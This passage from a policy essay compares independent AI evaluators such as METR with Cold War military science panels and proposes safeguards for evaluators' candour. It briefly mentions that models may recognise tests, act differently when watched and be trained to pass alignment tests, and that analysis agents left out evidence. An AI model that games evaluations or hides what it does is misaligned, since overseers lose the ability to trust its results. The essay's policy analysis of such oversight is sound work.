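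METR has a limited right to publish, stronger than JASON's but weaker than the National Academies'. It can also take its findings to other audiences, including the Senate. In September 2026, METR's president told a subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Bethe and York used the same kind of hearing to oppose Sentinel. But York could rely on physics that anyone could check, while evaluators often rely on company data that a senator may not be allowed to see.

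### Designs that would protect candour

Several changes follow from these weaknesses.

1. **Access by law.** The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do it and fine a developer that refuses. A similar American law would mean that a company could not end an evaluation by withdrawing an invitation.
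2. **Several funders.** Developers and governments could share the cost through a fund that neither controls, as the car industry and the Environmental Protection Agency do at the Health Effects Institute. A fixed levy would be safer than fees for each report, because a developer could not reward a friendly evaluator with more work.
3. **A right to publish by a set date.** The developer could still cut dangerous details and genuine trade secrets, but it would have to give its reasons within, say, 30 days. A deadline would prevent long delays like those to the Physical Society's 1987 report and the Academies' 2012 report.
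4. **A reader outside the company who sees everything.** A regulator or a committee of legislators could receive the full text, including the parts hidden from the public. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, but the developers write the summaries.
5. **Protection for employees who talk to evaluators.** California also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. An outside evaluator is not on that list, so the law would not clearly cover a conversation with METR.

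The fourth change would probably achieve the most with the fewest drawbacks. It would not require a company to reveal anything to its competitors, and it would have helped in November 2026, when METR could describe its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. The obvious danger is that governments leak and have interests of their own. An administration promoting or quarrelling with an AI company might misuse what it read. Sending the full text to a legislature as well as a regulator would reduce that danger but make the text harder to keep secret.

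A government could also license evaluators to gain some control over who does the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on the Frontier Act, another bill, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. A Californian proposal of 2025 came closer to licensing. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate some protection in court.

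A licence could require evaluators to be competent, disclose their funding and have no financial stake in the result. This would make it harder for a developer to hire a new evaluator willing to give it a favourable result. But the licensing body could refuse licences to critics, and officials choosing scientific advisers have often excluded people who had publicly criticised a policy. Large consultancies would also find the paperwork easier than small research groups, and the consultancies are more likely to want other business from developers. Legal protection for certified developers would add another difficulty, because certification would then be worth far more to a developer than the evaluator's fee.

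It is also unclear what the licensing exam would test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled how to measure the danger that people will lose control of AI. She also considered companies' safety claims too vague to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but was giving her own opinion, wanted evaluators to behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluator as well as the company, which would expose evaluators who were too friendly to companies.

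Her argument is stronger against detailed rules on test methods than against licensing. A government could license evaluators now based on their independence and access, and add technical standards once they exist. It would also be sensible to require licensed evaluators to register each assignment before starting and report how it ended, so that a developer could no longer hide four bad reviews and publish a favourable fifth.

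### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

A military department answers to the president and depends on Congress for money, so Congress can order a study and often get it, even if slowly. A private developer owes legislators nothing until they pass a law, but it has other audiences, including investors. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important risks. This may make some facts public, but the law protects investors from losses, so it covers risks to other people only if those risks would also affect the share price.

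The army and air force supplied Eisenhower's scientists with criticism of each other's missile defences, and rival AI companies could do the same for evaluators. But if a company delays a model because of a bad review, a competitor may release one just as risky. AI developers can use this risk to argue against delay, as the Pentagon sometimes did about the Soviet Union. Their competitors may be in the same city, and they have better information than the Pentagon had about how close those competitors are.

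A larger difference is how quickly AI systems change. JASON could return to the plutonium question 13 years after its 2006 report and find the same pits in the same warheads. METR's review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared 113 days later, on 5 November. That was much faster than the three years the National Academies spent on missile defence, but METR had already tested a newer Anthropic model by 1 September. Periodic reports by outside panels will usually describe an outdated system. This is the best argument for embedding evaluators in a company, despite the danger that they will grow too close to it.

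Experts without industry ties are scarce in AI. University physicists could check the army's claims about decoys with their own calculations, but few universities can afford to train a leading AI model. The UK institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and a rule against hiring from industry would have excluded many of the people most likely to notice a misleading test. Reed defended the National Academy's industry experts on similar grounds in the 1970s. The argument is more convincing for AI, although it justifies hiring people who used to work for developers more than people who hope to work for them again.

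The measures are also in dispute. An AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, whereas a decoy balloon in space follows the same path as a warhead whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Training can also teach a model to do well on the tests that measure alignment. JASON's finding that the bombing of North Vietnam had no measurable effect also depended on the measures used, but an AI model can itself help to hide the effect being studied.

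Evaluators increasingly depend on AI in their own work, too. The Hugging Face investigators had to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million other stored entries, far more than a small team could read. They used analysis agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. The investigators caught at least some of these mistakes. No military panel had to rely on a contractor's product to read the evidence about that contractor. Using a model from a different developer would be an easy improvement, but would not fully solve the problem.

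These differences weaken some lessons from the military cases more than others. The evidence that a report's owner can delay or cut it does not depend on physics or on who owns the technology, and Anthropic's cuts in November fit it. The idea that a panel of outsiders can work out the truth from first principles in one summer applies much less well to AI.

### The case for confidential advice

Many of the protections described above assume a conflict between the evaluator and the developer. Anthropic and others argue that cooperation gets better results. Some information about AI models would help criminals or competitors, so a company will show it only to people it trusts to keep it private. Anthropic says that giving METR employee-like access is meant to reduce the gap between what the company knows and what its evaluators know. An adversarial evaluator with full rights to publish but no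 legal right of entry might see only what is already public.

Private exchanges can also correct mistakes before they do harm. Anthropic revised its February 2026 report after METR's criticism. During the first such exercise, which led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company gave METR drafts, and both changed their documents. A public quarrel might have made the company defend its survey instead of correcting it. Private advice likewise let Eisenhower and Kennedy turn down missile defence without admitting a public defeat.

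Confidential advice looks much the same from outside whether or not it works. If an evaluator persuades a company to delay a dangerous model, neither may ever mention it, and nobody will mention it if the evaluator fails and keeps quiet to preserve its access. Primack and von Hippel thought that advisers tend to overestimate what their future private advice will achieve, and an evaluator whose business depends on access has more reason than a professor to make that mistake.

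Cotra argued that most evidence should be public unless there is a specific reason to withhold it. She accepted that evaluators will have to negotiate over trade secrets, and that METR had not published everything about its own methods in the Hugging Face case. Her strongest argument is that developers find it legally and socially difficult to share details with one another in private, so they learn about safety methods mainly from what their rivals publish. Advice that stays inside one company may therefore improve only that company's practices.

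METR's terms for the November assessment are a reasonable compromise for now. Anthropic kept its secrets, and METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers how much of the evidence was missing. The terms would be stronger if a regulator could read the missing evidence and Anthropic could not withdraw METR's access after a review it disliked.
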